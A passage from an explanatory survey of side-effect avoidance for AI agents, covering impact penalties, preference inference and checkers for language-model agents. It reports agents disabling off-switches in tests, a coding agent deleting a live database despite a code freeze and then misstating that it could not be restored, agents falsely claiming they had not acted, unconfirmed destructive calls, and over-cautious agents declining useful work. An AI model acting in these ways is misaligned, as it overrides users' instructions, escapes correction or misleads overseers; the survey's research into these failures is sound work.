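R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

λ plays the role of β. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects under each auxiliary function. Dividing by the total prospects makes the penalty independent of whether the auxiliary rewards are large or small numbers.

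Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also counts gains, to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If people are about to turn the agent off, it can achieve more by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed the problem in tests with the inaction baseline, where agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch in most versions, while those penalized for all changes left it alone. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful improvements.

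Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids with 30 random auxiliary functions. The agent could wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off-switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. They also changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | What it got wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility preservation | Nothing |
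| Same, without simulating delayed effects | Off-switch |
| Same, starting state as baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Same, inaction from the start as baseline | Rescued vase |
| Same, counting losses only | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, rescued vase |

Relative reachability did worse here, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and those two choices caused the same failures in the other rows. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well. The table is therefore good evidence about baselines and about counting gains, but little evidence about whether random goals are better than reachable states.

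The off-switch example shows why the agent has to simulate several steps ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. Comparing these two values gives a penalty of only 1, even though disabling the switch lets the agent collect 250 points instead of being shut down. An agent that simulates doing nothing until the shutdown happens gets the full penalty for disabling the switch.

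The method needed surprisingly few auxiliary functions, and five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. A broken machine, for example, hinders nearly every goal that involves machines.

### A larger test in SafeLife

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Its levels are randomly generated and have billions of possible states, and disturbing a pattern can cause changes elsewhere. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the game as a benchmark for research on side effects, which it called a large and unsolved problem.

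*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, using a single auxiliary reward function. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the grid into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green patterns at the end of a game differed from what they would have been without the agent, though nobody had told the agent that the green cells mattered.

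The table compares the agent with one that had the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% as many | Higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, the penalty improved the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning, which would not help an agent that already had the best policy.

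They also tried a simple penalty on the number of cells that differed from the start. In the three tasks without random yellow cells, it prevented side effects about as well or better, though the agent earned less reward. With the yellow cells, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. This penalty is therefore competitive when only the agent changes the world, but nearly useless when the world also changes by itself.

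The results depend on details that are hard to predict. When the researchers replaced the trained network with a random formula, the agent did well in the task with yellow cells but barely reduced side effects in the others. The main results come from levels the agent had trained on, eight per task. When the researchers used a new level for every game in one task, a version of the method still clearly reduced side effects without a loss of reward. The penalty shapes only the final policy, so the agent can still do damage while learning.

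### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. If it breaks the vase, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase. So besides the task reward, the agent receives

β · D(s_T) · Σ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps needed to reach i from the current state s_T. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next task.

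On its own, this bonus causes interference. For example, a world might move irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent stops it, like sushi on its way to a customer. If both states are equally likely as future tasks and γ is 0.99, the agent gets about twice the bonus by keeping the world in the first state, because it can still reach both.

Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent with an imaginary twin that has done nothing since the start. Both head for the future goal, and the first to arrive waits for the other. If the twin needs Nᵢ′ steps, the agent's bonus for the task becomes γ to the power of max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′). The agent gains nothing from goals the twin can't reach, such as those involving uneaten sushi. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, an agent with no task of its own can then do no better than follow the baseline. In such an environment,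 the bonus also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start, so the paper mainly adds a reason for using that measure and a proof about interference.

The table shows the average number of unwanted events per game. In the coin worlds, the agent has to collect coins and can get to them faster by shoving boxes against walls.

| Agent | Sushi | Vase | Box | Coins, two boxes | Coins, three boxes |
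|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no twin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with twin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with twin, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second row shows the omelette problem. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so once it has collected one it can't return to the starting state, and it has no further reason to be careful with the boxes. The last row uses a neural network to estimate the bonus. It is the only version that could handle three boxes, and it still wedged about one box per game.

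All these measures reward the agent for keeping its options open. Amodei and colleagues had considered nearly the opposite, penalizing influence so that the agent would avoid positions from which it could easily do damage. One measure of influence is empowerment, roughly the number of different futures the agent can reliably bring about. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing a loss of empowerment would miss some damage, because an agent that destroys one object and replaces it with another may have as many options as before.

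### How strong the penalty should be

The agent ignores the penalty if the weight β is too low and does nothing if it is too high. With attainable utility preservation, one can sometimes calculate the weight λ above which the agent stops doing its task. In the small grids, the game ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the value it could still get from other rewards drops to zero. The penalty fraction is then 1 and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. No such formula was available for SafeLife, where the agent worked well with λ = 0.1, became more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving at higher values.

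In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but outside an experiment the designer has no such measure, and a designer who had one could use it as the reward.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a very high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. A plan with reward r and penalty p beats doing nothing once λ falls below r/p, so among plans that complete the task equally well, the one with the lowest penalty is the first to beat doing nothing. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues uses a similar rule, taking the highest β at which the agent still earns its full task reward. Both rules work without anyone knowing what the side effects are, but they find the plan with the least *measured* impact,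 which is the least harmful plan only if the measure ranks harms as people would.

More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposed adjusting λ while the agent is in use. It replaces the attainable utilities with any scoring function and sets λ with conformal methods, statistical techniques that keep an error rate near a chosen level. Unlike the earlier penalties, this method guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The guarantee is most useful when each single failure is tolerable, and it does little to protect an irreplaceable object.

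### Counting what others lose

Relative reachability gives almost no penalty to a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, because only shorter agents lose access to it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed the method in *Be Considerate* for this problem. The robot counts other agents' expected future reward along with its own, as it also does in the kitchen experiments that extended the method.

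A tall robot treats putting an object on a high shelf as a side effect to avoid if a shorter agent is likely to want the object. To do this, the robot needs a description of who else will use the place, what they may want and how they will act. It has no reason to protect anyone missing from that description.

### Preferences that people have already expressed

A room that people live in contains evidence of what they want. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for inferring preferences from such evidence. According to a survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. It gives more weight to preferences that would make the present state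 a likely result of people's actions, then pursues its task together with the preferences it has inferred.

The method takes no effort from the user, and unlike an impact penalty, it can distinguish changes people would mind from ones they wouldn't. But the agent needs to know how the world works, because an intact vase is evidence of care only if a careless person would probably have broken it. Krakovna and colleagues also expect the method to make the agent interfere where the world changes by itself, because it treats the starting state as the desirable one.

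The reward function that the designer wrote is another source of evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence and not as a complete statement of the designer's objective. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and it considers every true objective that would explain this choice.

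Suppose a designer tests a robot in a room with bare floors and writes a reward of −1 per step. The true objective might have no penalty for crossing a carpet, or it might have a penalty of 20. The designer would have written the same reward function in either case, because the test room had no carpet, so the robot treats both as possible. When it later meets a carpet that would save it three steps, a risk-averse robot plans for the worse case and walks around the carpet.

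Experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this method can reduce side effects. Krakovna and colleagues point out two limits. The agent treats the written reward as correct in the situations it was written for, so it does not correct mistakes there, and a risk-averse agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method does not scale to large, complex settings, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

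### The switch room again

The room with the switch shows how these methods differ from asking. Assume the robot can't clean the carpet, but can close any door it opens and put the boxes back. The owner is about to throw the carpet away and doesn't care if it gets dirty, but door d2 has to stay shut because of the cat.

With relative reachability and γ_r = 1, dirtying the carpet puts half of all states out of reach and has a deviation of 0.5. Opening d2 has a deviation of 0, because the robot can close it again. If the carpet route saves three steps at 1 point each, a robot with the stepwise baseline avoids the carpet but lets the cat out whenever β is above 6. If β is lower, it crosses the carpet, which happens to be right for this owner but would be wrong for one who values the carpet. No value of β gives the robot a reason to keep the door shut. Discounting with γ_r = 0.99 hardly helps,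 because opening the door then has a deviation of at most 0.005, a tiny fraction of the carpet's.

The future-task bonus gives the same ranking, since this room involves no chance. Attainable utility preservation probably does too. With random auxiliary functions, an action the robot can reverse in one step barely changes how well it could do on them, while a permanent stain changes this a lot. A robot using *Be Considerate* would keep d2 shut only if its description of the household included somebody who wants the cat indoors.

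A robot that infers preferences from the room would notice that the carpet is still clean even though it lies on the quickest way to the switch, and would conclude that people take care of it. People did so until they decided to replace it, but the robot can't see that decision in the room. The closed door is weaker evidence, because people can close a door without caring much about it. Under inverse reward design, the outcome depends on the room the designer had in mind. If that test room had neither carpets nor closed doors, a sufficiently cautious robot avoids both, which rules out all four routes. It is then in the same position as Zhang and colleagues' robot before its first question.

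That robot asks whether it may dirty the carpet, is told that it may, and crosses. If the owner wanted to keep the carpet, the robot would need to ask a second question, about d2. It could not learn these answers by inspecting the room, because they depend on things only the owner knows, namely the plan to buy a new carpet and the worry about the cat.

Krakovna and colleagues object that feature-based methods, such as Zhang and colleagues', require somebody to supply the features, and that it is unclear how well an agent can generalize from human oversight to new situations. They suggest using an impact penalty as the agent's first guess and correcting it with human feedback. The agent should then need to ask fewer questions about permanent damage, but it would not protect the cat if it asked only about changes with a high penalty.

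### A direct comparison

In a 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared an impact penalty with learning from feedback on the box-pushing and driving tasks. The robot with the impact penalty reduced its task reward by 0.8 times the deviation, and it caused many side effects however much feedback it received. The robot that ranked its task above avoiding side effects, and used slack to limit the loss in task performance, did much better after 500 queries of the same kind.

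This experiment tested a modified version of relative reachability. The original method assumes that the agent can predict its effects, but the robot's model left out its side effects, so the researchers say a direct comparison was not feasible. In their version, the robot used what it had learned about side effects from feedback to calculate deviation. With perfect knowledge of the side effects, it did far better and sometimes came close to the best possible result. Most of the failure therefore came from what the robot had learned, not from the idea of penalizing deviation.

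The reason the same feedback was good enough for the other robot is less obvious. One possible reason is that a robot using a weighted sum needs penalties of the right size, because it weighs them against extra steps, while a robot that minimizes side effects within a slack limit mainly needs to know which routes are worse than others. As noted earlier, the program also may not have applied the slack as the paper describes.

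The range of β was also narrow. Saisubramanian and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 because they wanted to prioritize the task, and 0.8 gave the best balance in training. Krakovna and colleagues had searched values up to 300. The experiment still shows that an impact penalty cannot make up for a model that omits the side effect.

The last table compares these approaches with those from earlier sections. Each guarantee holds only if the agent has the model listed in the third column.

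| Approach | Who decides what is bad | Model the agent needs | Guarantee | Human effort | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions checked during planning | Whoever writes the rules | All effects of each action | No plan breaks a rule | Writing the rules | Damage that no rule mentions |
| Counting a plan's side effects | The designer, by choosing what to count | All effects of each action | Lowest possible count | None, or listing other agents' goals | Trivial and serious changes count the same |
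| Asking about features | The user | All effects, in terms the user understands | No change without permission, if the answers are right | A few answers | Mistaken permission, or too many possible policies to compute |
| Penalties learned from feedback | The person giving feedback | The task, and the features that trigger side effects | Limited loss on the task | Up to hundreds of judgements | Damage while learning |
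| Changing the environment | The user | The task only | Side effects no worse than before, if the user knows the robot's policy | Physical changes | Obstacles for other people and robots |
| Impact penalties on the agent's own options | The designer, through the measure, the baseline and β | Effects of acting and of doing nothing | Usually no limit on damage | Tuning β | Avoids harmless permanent changes and allows harmful reversible ones |
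| *Be Considerate* | The people in the agent's model | Effects, and what others want and do | No limit on damage | Describing the other people | Harm to anyone the model omits |
| Preferences inferred from the initial state | People, through what they did earlier | Effects, and how people behave | No limit on damage | None | Outdated or accidental arrangements look like wishes |
| Inverse reward design | The designer, through the written reward | Effects, and the situations the designer had in mind | No limit on damage | Writing one reward function | Avoids everything new, good or bad |

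## Side effects of language-model agents

The guarantees of the earlier methods depend on a written or learned description of the world's features, the possible actions and their effects. A language-model agent usually has no such description. It consists of a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and tools, which are functions the model can call to read a file, send an email or click a button. The user describes a task in ordinary words. The model writes a plan or just the next step, calls a tool, reads the result as text and continues.

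These agents increasingly change things instead of only looking up information. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that modify something rose from 27% to 65% of tool use, as estimated from downloads. Most of these modifying tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some make payments.

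A language-model agent has no list of features, so it can't compare every variable before and after its plan or work out which few features to ask about. It also sees only a small part of the world at a time, such as one web page or the output of one command. Most importantly, it has no exact transition function, so a language model has to predict what each action will do. It can predict consequences that no handwritten model includes, and may well predict, for example, that deleting a file will break a document that imports it. But its predictions may be wrong, so passing the check doesn't prove that a plan is safe.

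### Simulating an action before taking it

On a real website, an agent can't place an order just to find out what happens and then go back. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, therefore had the agent simulate its actions first. Their program, WebDreamer, works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page and discards irrelevant ones.
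2. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. To look further ahead, it proposes another action on the predicted page and describes the result of that.
4. A language model rates each simulated path as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages the ratings over several simulations.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest score, reads the real page that results, and starts again.

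With GPT-4o, simulation raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on copies of three websites, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on real websites. An agent that explored the copies by clicking and backtracking did slightly better, at 26.2%, but it took four to five times as long and needed a site that the researchers could reset. When Gu and colleagues had the model rate the actions without simulating them, most of the improvement disappeared, so the predictions seem to contain useful information.

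Looking one step ahead worked best. With two or three steps, the model tended to propose actions that weren't available on the predicted page, and all the paths began to look about equally good. This is a serious limitation for finding side effects, because many appear only later.

WebDreamer also rates only progress on the task. If one button buys the right product and another buys it along with a subscription, both can score 1. The simulated outcome may well include the subscription, but no step compares the predicted changes with what the user asked for. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes simulators like WebDreamer's, which help an agent choose between possible futures, from verifiers, which screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed. An agent needs something like a verifier to avoid side effects.

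*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that forcing agents to simulate the future sometimes lowered their performance and caused new kinds of failure. The paper warns that agents may rely too much on a simulated future or misinterpret it.

### Returning a flagged action for revision

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a Python project running, and the project needs a newer version of Python than the computer has. The agent proposes upgrading the computer's main Python installation. This would let the project run, but it may break system services that depend on the old version, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, observed such a case and built a checker to catch actions like this.

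The checker is a language model that receives a description of the screen, the task, the current plan, the last few steps, the proposed action and a list of safety policies. Another language model has extracted these policies from written safety documents. The checker returns:

- the change it expects on the screen;
- the effect it expects on the rest of the task, such as an obstacle that nobody can undo;
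- the policies that the action would violate, with an explanation for each.

A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score is within the limit, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. This is the same process of finding a side effect and replanning, but with written predictions in place of features. The checker predicts later effects directly instead of simulating each step in turn, which avoids the build-up of errors that limited WebDreamer.

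The number of attempts is limited, but the printed algorithm doesn't specify what the agent should do when it runs out. The safe choice would be to stop and tell the user.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks with an agent based on GPT-4o. OS-Harm includes tasks in desktop programs where the agent might misbehave on its own, for example by storing a password in plain text. WASP tests whether web agents obey malicious instructions planted in web pages, so OS-Harm is the better guide to side effects.

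| Safeguard | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Agent receives the policies | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without predicting consequences | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Giving the agent only the policies made it safer but less successful, while SafePred improved both safety and task success. The explanations probably account for much of this. When Chen and colleagues had the checkers label single actions from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, a much smaller difference than the gap in completed tasks.

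There is less evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, its main purpose. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent with no safeguard already followed the policies 93.2% of the time, which left little to improve. The evidence is also limited because a language model judged compliance.

SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. If these errors were independent, a harmless task with 20 actions would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. This error rate is tolerable when the agent only has to revise the flagged action, but a checker that ended the task at the first alarm would stop most harmless tasks of that length.

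The method also needs a capable language model as the checker. With the two best models, the agent completed 35% and 38% of the OS-Harm tasks. With the other four, it completed 19% to 24%, about the same as with no safeguard. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for danger.

### Predicting risk without describing the consequence

A checker that writes out its predictions is slow because it has to generate text before every action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text with numbers. Its checker takes about 25 milliseconds per action, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the paper's tests.

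DreamGuard compresses everything that has happened so far into a memory of fixed size. When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network predicts the next state of this memory and computes two risk scores from it, one for immediate harm and one for harm that is building up over several steps. For example, an agent might expose an internal file by finding it, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link, even though each step looks routine.

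To learn the second score, the network needs examples of runs in which people have marked the first harmful step. Earlier steps within a certain range also count as risky, but less so the further they are from the harm. A step n steps before the harm has the target value

exp(−(n − 1) / ρ)

where ρ controls how quickly the value falls. With ρ = 2, the step just before the harm has a target of 1, and the one before that has a target of about 0.61.

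During a run, DreamGuard smooths the second score with a moving average and with an average over the most recent steps. It then combines both averages with the immediate score so that a high value in any of the three raises the total. Without the weights, scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.75. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate score is too high and puts it on hold if the total is too high.

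Lin and colleagues set both limits using runs known to be safe. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, they would take the highest score from each run, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the 95th as the limit. This method reliably meets the target only if later runs resemble those 99.

The next table compares DreamGuard with SafePred in the tests by Lin and colleagues. It shows the share of harmful runs that each checker caught and the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm.

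| Benchmark | DreamGuard: caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard has an advantage on SafetyDrift because Lin and colleagues trained it and set its limits on other runs from that benchmark. The percentages also suggest that the test had only 27 harmful and 27 safe runs, in which case 3.7% is one false alarm. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard raised a false alarm in almost a third of the safe runs, so the limits did not transfer well. SafePred did far worse here than in its own paper, which suggests that its results depend heavily on the type of task and the policies it receives.

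DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action, and its score doesn't identify which consequence to avoid, so an agent that learns only that an action is too risky has little to guide its replanning. A system could sensibly run the fast checker on every action and the slow one only on actions the fast checker flags, though neither paper tests this.

### Declaring what each tool changes

An agent has less to predict if each tool comes with a statement of its effects. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets providers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or idempotent (calling it twice has the same result as calling it once). The standard describes these marks as hints that programs should not rely on for security.

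Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, turned this idea into a test environment called EffectWorld. Every tool in it declares whether it is idempotent, which data it reads and writes, and which of four kinds of effect it has:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Only computes something | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
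| Read | Looks something up | Find events in a calendar | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected | Move an event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Can't be taken back | Delete an event, send an email, pay | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Kovalenko and Redchych classify actions by their consequences rather than by what happens inside the computer. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but they count it as destructive because nobody can undo it once the recipients have read it.

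The declarations let a program check an agent's behaviour without a human or a language model as judge. The program replays the agent's calls from the same starting state and checks that the user confirmed every destructive call, that the agent read the relevant data before each write, and that it didn't repeat a write that isn't idempotent. It also compares the final state with the goal. The agent fails the task if it changed anything that wasn't part of the goal.

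This check resembles Weld and Etzioni's, which also relies on a list of each action's effects, but Kovalenko and Redchych used theirs mainly to score agents after they had acted and to prepare training examples. By default, the model sees only the rules in ordinary words, not the declarations.

### What small models learned from the declarations

Kovalenko and Redchych tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 498 office tasks, such as cancelling meetings and answering emails. It succeeded in 53% of the tasks, made 94 destructive tool calls without confirmation, and changed something unrelated in 10% of the tasks. After they trained it on about 6,000 correct examples from similar office tasks and 15,000 public examples of tool use, it succeeded in 99% of the tasks, made almost no unconfirmed destructive calls, and changed nothing unrelated.

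It also did better on kinds of office tasks that were missing from the training examples. In this harder test, which mixed familiar and new kinds of tasks, success rose from 52% to 81%, and rule violations fell from 0.15 to 0.004 per task. But the model never learned to ask which of two people with the same first name the user meant. In one version of the experiment, it invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings.

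The most important test used an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. Kovalenko and Redchych tried several kinds of training, and the table shows the results of each on 547 shopping tasks.

| Training | Success | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Tasks with unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 | 2.2% |
| Standard examples | 82.6% | 24 | 7.7% |
| Standard, with effects written into the tool descriptions | 83.9% | 19 | 5.3% |
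| Standard, plus declining when the necessary tool is missing | 77.9% | 42 | 3.8% |
| Standard, plus declining when the available tools almost fit | 73.9% | 64 | 4.6% |
| Standard, then learning to prefer good steps to bad ones | 67.1% | 5 | 1.5% |

Standard training made the model more successful in the shop, but it also more than tripled both the destructive calls it made without confirmation and the unrelated changes. The model had apparently learned to ask for confirmation before using particular office tools, not before using destructive tools in general. In one task, it bought a product with the user's permission, and when the user complained about the wording of its answer, it placed the same order twice more.

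When the tool descriptions stated the effects, the number of unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, and the related drop in violations per task was not statistically significant. Only one kind of training in the table made the model safer than the original, and it also made the model less successful. Standard training also raised the number of unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop for three other small models, from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39.

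These results are a good reason to enforce the declarations outside the model. The program that carries out the calls could refuse a destructive call until the user has confirmed it, whatever the model has learned. However, the user may still confirm the wrong thing. In EffectWorld, a scripted user agreed to every proposal it recognised, including proposals to act on the wrong item, and the checker counted those as confirmed.

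Enforcement also depends on accurate declarations, which are hard to write for general-purpose tools. A tool that cancels an order has one clear effect, but one that clicks anywhere on a screen or runs any command can do almost anything. If it is declared destructive, the user has to confirm every use, and otherwise the declaration offers no protection. The checker therefore has to examine each command or click, which again means predicting its effect. According to Stein, general-purpose tools account for much of the growth in tools that change things. Trofimov and Novikov, cited by Kovalenko and Redchych, counted 98,291 tools and found that existing marks are common but too coarse to specify what a call does.

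### Measuring side effects in the final state

EffectWorld's test for unrelated changes follows an approach used in *AppWorld* (Trivedi et al., 2024). According to Kovalenko and Redchych, AppWorld runs an agent's code in nine simulated apps, then checks the final contents of their databases for both the changes the user wanted and changes nobody asked for. An agent that pays the right person but also deletes an old message fails the test.

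The comparison is similar to Klassen and colleagues' count of changed fluents, except that the benchmark's designers specify which changes each task permits. This is much easier in a simulation than in real life, where nobody has a complete copy of the world or a list of every acceptable change. Both methods miss temporary changes, such as an agent making a private file public for an hour.

Later benchmarks also look at what the agent does while carrying out the task. *ClawsBench* (2026) gives agents simulated mail, calendar and document services. Kovalenko and Redchych report that agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of its runs, even with every form of support the benchmark provides. They also cite work by Jiapeng Li (2026) on duplicate actions, which can happen when, for example, an agent doesn't know whether its first attempt to send a payment worked. In episodes where the first attempt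 was still in progress or the request had arrived twice, leading models repeated the action 56% to 74% of the time.

AI companies publish some results of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), a coding model, OpenAI explains that a request to clean up a folder can lead a model to delete work permanently. Earlier Codex models were more likely to try destructive commands when they came across the user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. The new model scored 0.75 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking for permission.

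### Knowing when not to act

An agent can avoid every side effect by doing nothing, so a test that counts only side effects rewards useless agents. For example, when Kovalenko and Redchych trained Falcon3-3B, another small model, with extra examples of declining, it broke none of the rules in any of the three tests. But in the shop it made almost no tool calls, and its success rate was 17%, half its rate with standard training.

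*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but not the other. In one task, for example, the agent has to check that a document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the other, the official register lists the approved version as 2025, so the agent should point out the conflict instead of writing the briefing.

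Liu and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. For tasks that change something, a program checks whether the agent made the critical tool call, and a language model checks whether the agent's answer matches. To abstain correctly, the agent has to openly refuse or ask a question, not just stop.

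The benchmark covers eight reasons not to act, including missing information, contradictory instructions, a failed tool and a risk that appears only halfway through the task. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The table shows three examples and the average.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
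| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models had almost the same score. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more of the legitimate tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining. Opus may have failed some legitimate tasks because it was too cautious, but its failures also include tasks that it tried to complete.

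More capable agents were not reliably better at abstaining. Within each model, success on one task of a pair was almost uncorrelated with success on the other. The agents were also no more careful with tasks that would change something, abstaining correctly in 58.5% of them, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

In 74% of the failures where an obstacle appeared only during the task, the agent continued after the problem had appeared in a tool's output. Better prediction would not have helped in these cases, because the agent already had the information it needed to stop.

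Sometimes an agent did the damage before refusing. In one task, the user asked for a flight to be cancelled and rebooked, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before mentioning the contradiction, which left the user without a flight. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action and then claimed that it hadn't. This is especially harmful because the user has no reason to look for the damage.

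A planner can prevent the flight problem by putting checks before actions that can't be undone. The agent would confirm that a suitable seat was available and that the instructions made sense before cancelling the old booking. The planner has to identify which action is irreversible, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen afterwards.

### A deleted production database

Stein lists deleted live databases among the mistakes that agents have made in real use. The best-known case occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make changes. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

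The process failed at the check between proposing the action and carrying it out. The code freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent had permission to change the live database, so nothing outside the language model could stop the command to delete it. Lemkin had already told the agent what he wanted, so it didn't need to ask. Its model of the world was probably adequate too, since it is easy to predict that such a command will delete data.

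If the command had been marked as destructive and a separate program had enforced the mark, the agent would have had to wait for Lemkin's confirmation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a different fix, which was to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This is like covering the rug before the robot arrives. An agent working on the development copy can still run the wrong command, but it can't reach the customers' data.

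## How people correct and approve whole plans

A confirmation step would have protected Lemkin's database only if he had read the command before approving it. In most of the methods so far, the agent asks people about one feature or action at a time. People can also review a complete plan and either approve it or object to part of it and get a new one. One objection can change many steps, but the person has to notice that something is wrong, and the system has to interpret the objection correctly.

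### From an objection to a constraint

*PlanCritic* (Burns, Hughes and Sycara, 2024) presents a system that turns objections in ordinary language into constraints for a symbolic planner. A later version, *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024), describes the system in more detail. In the main example, one vessel has to find underwater debris in a waterway, another has to remove debris, and a third has to tow a derelict ship through the waterway.

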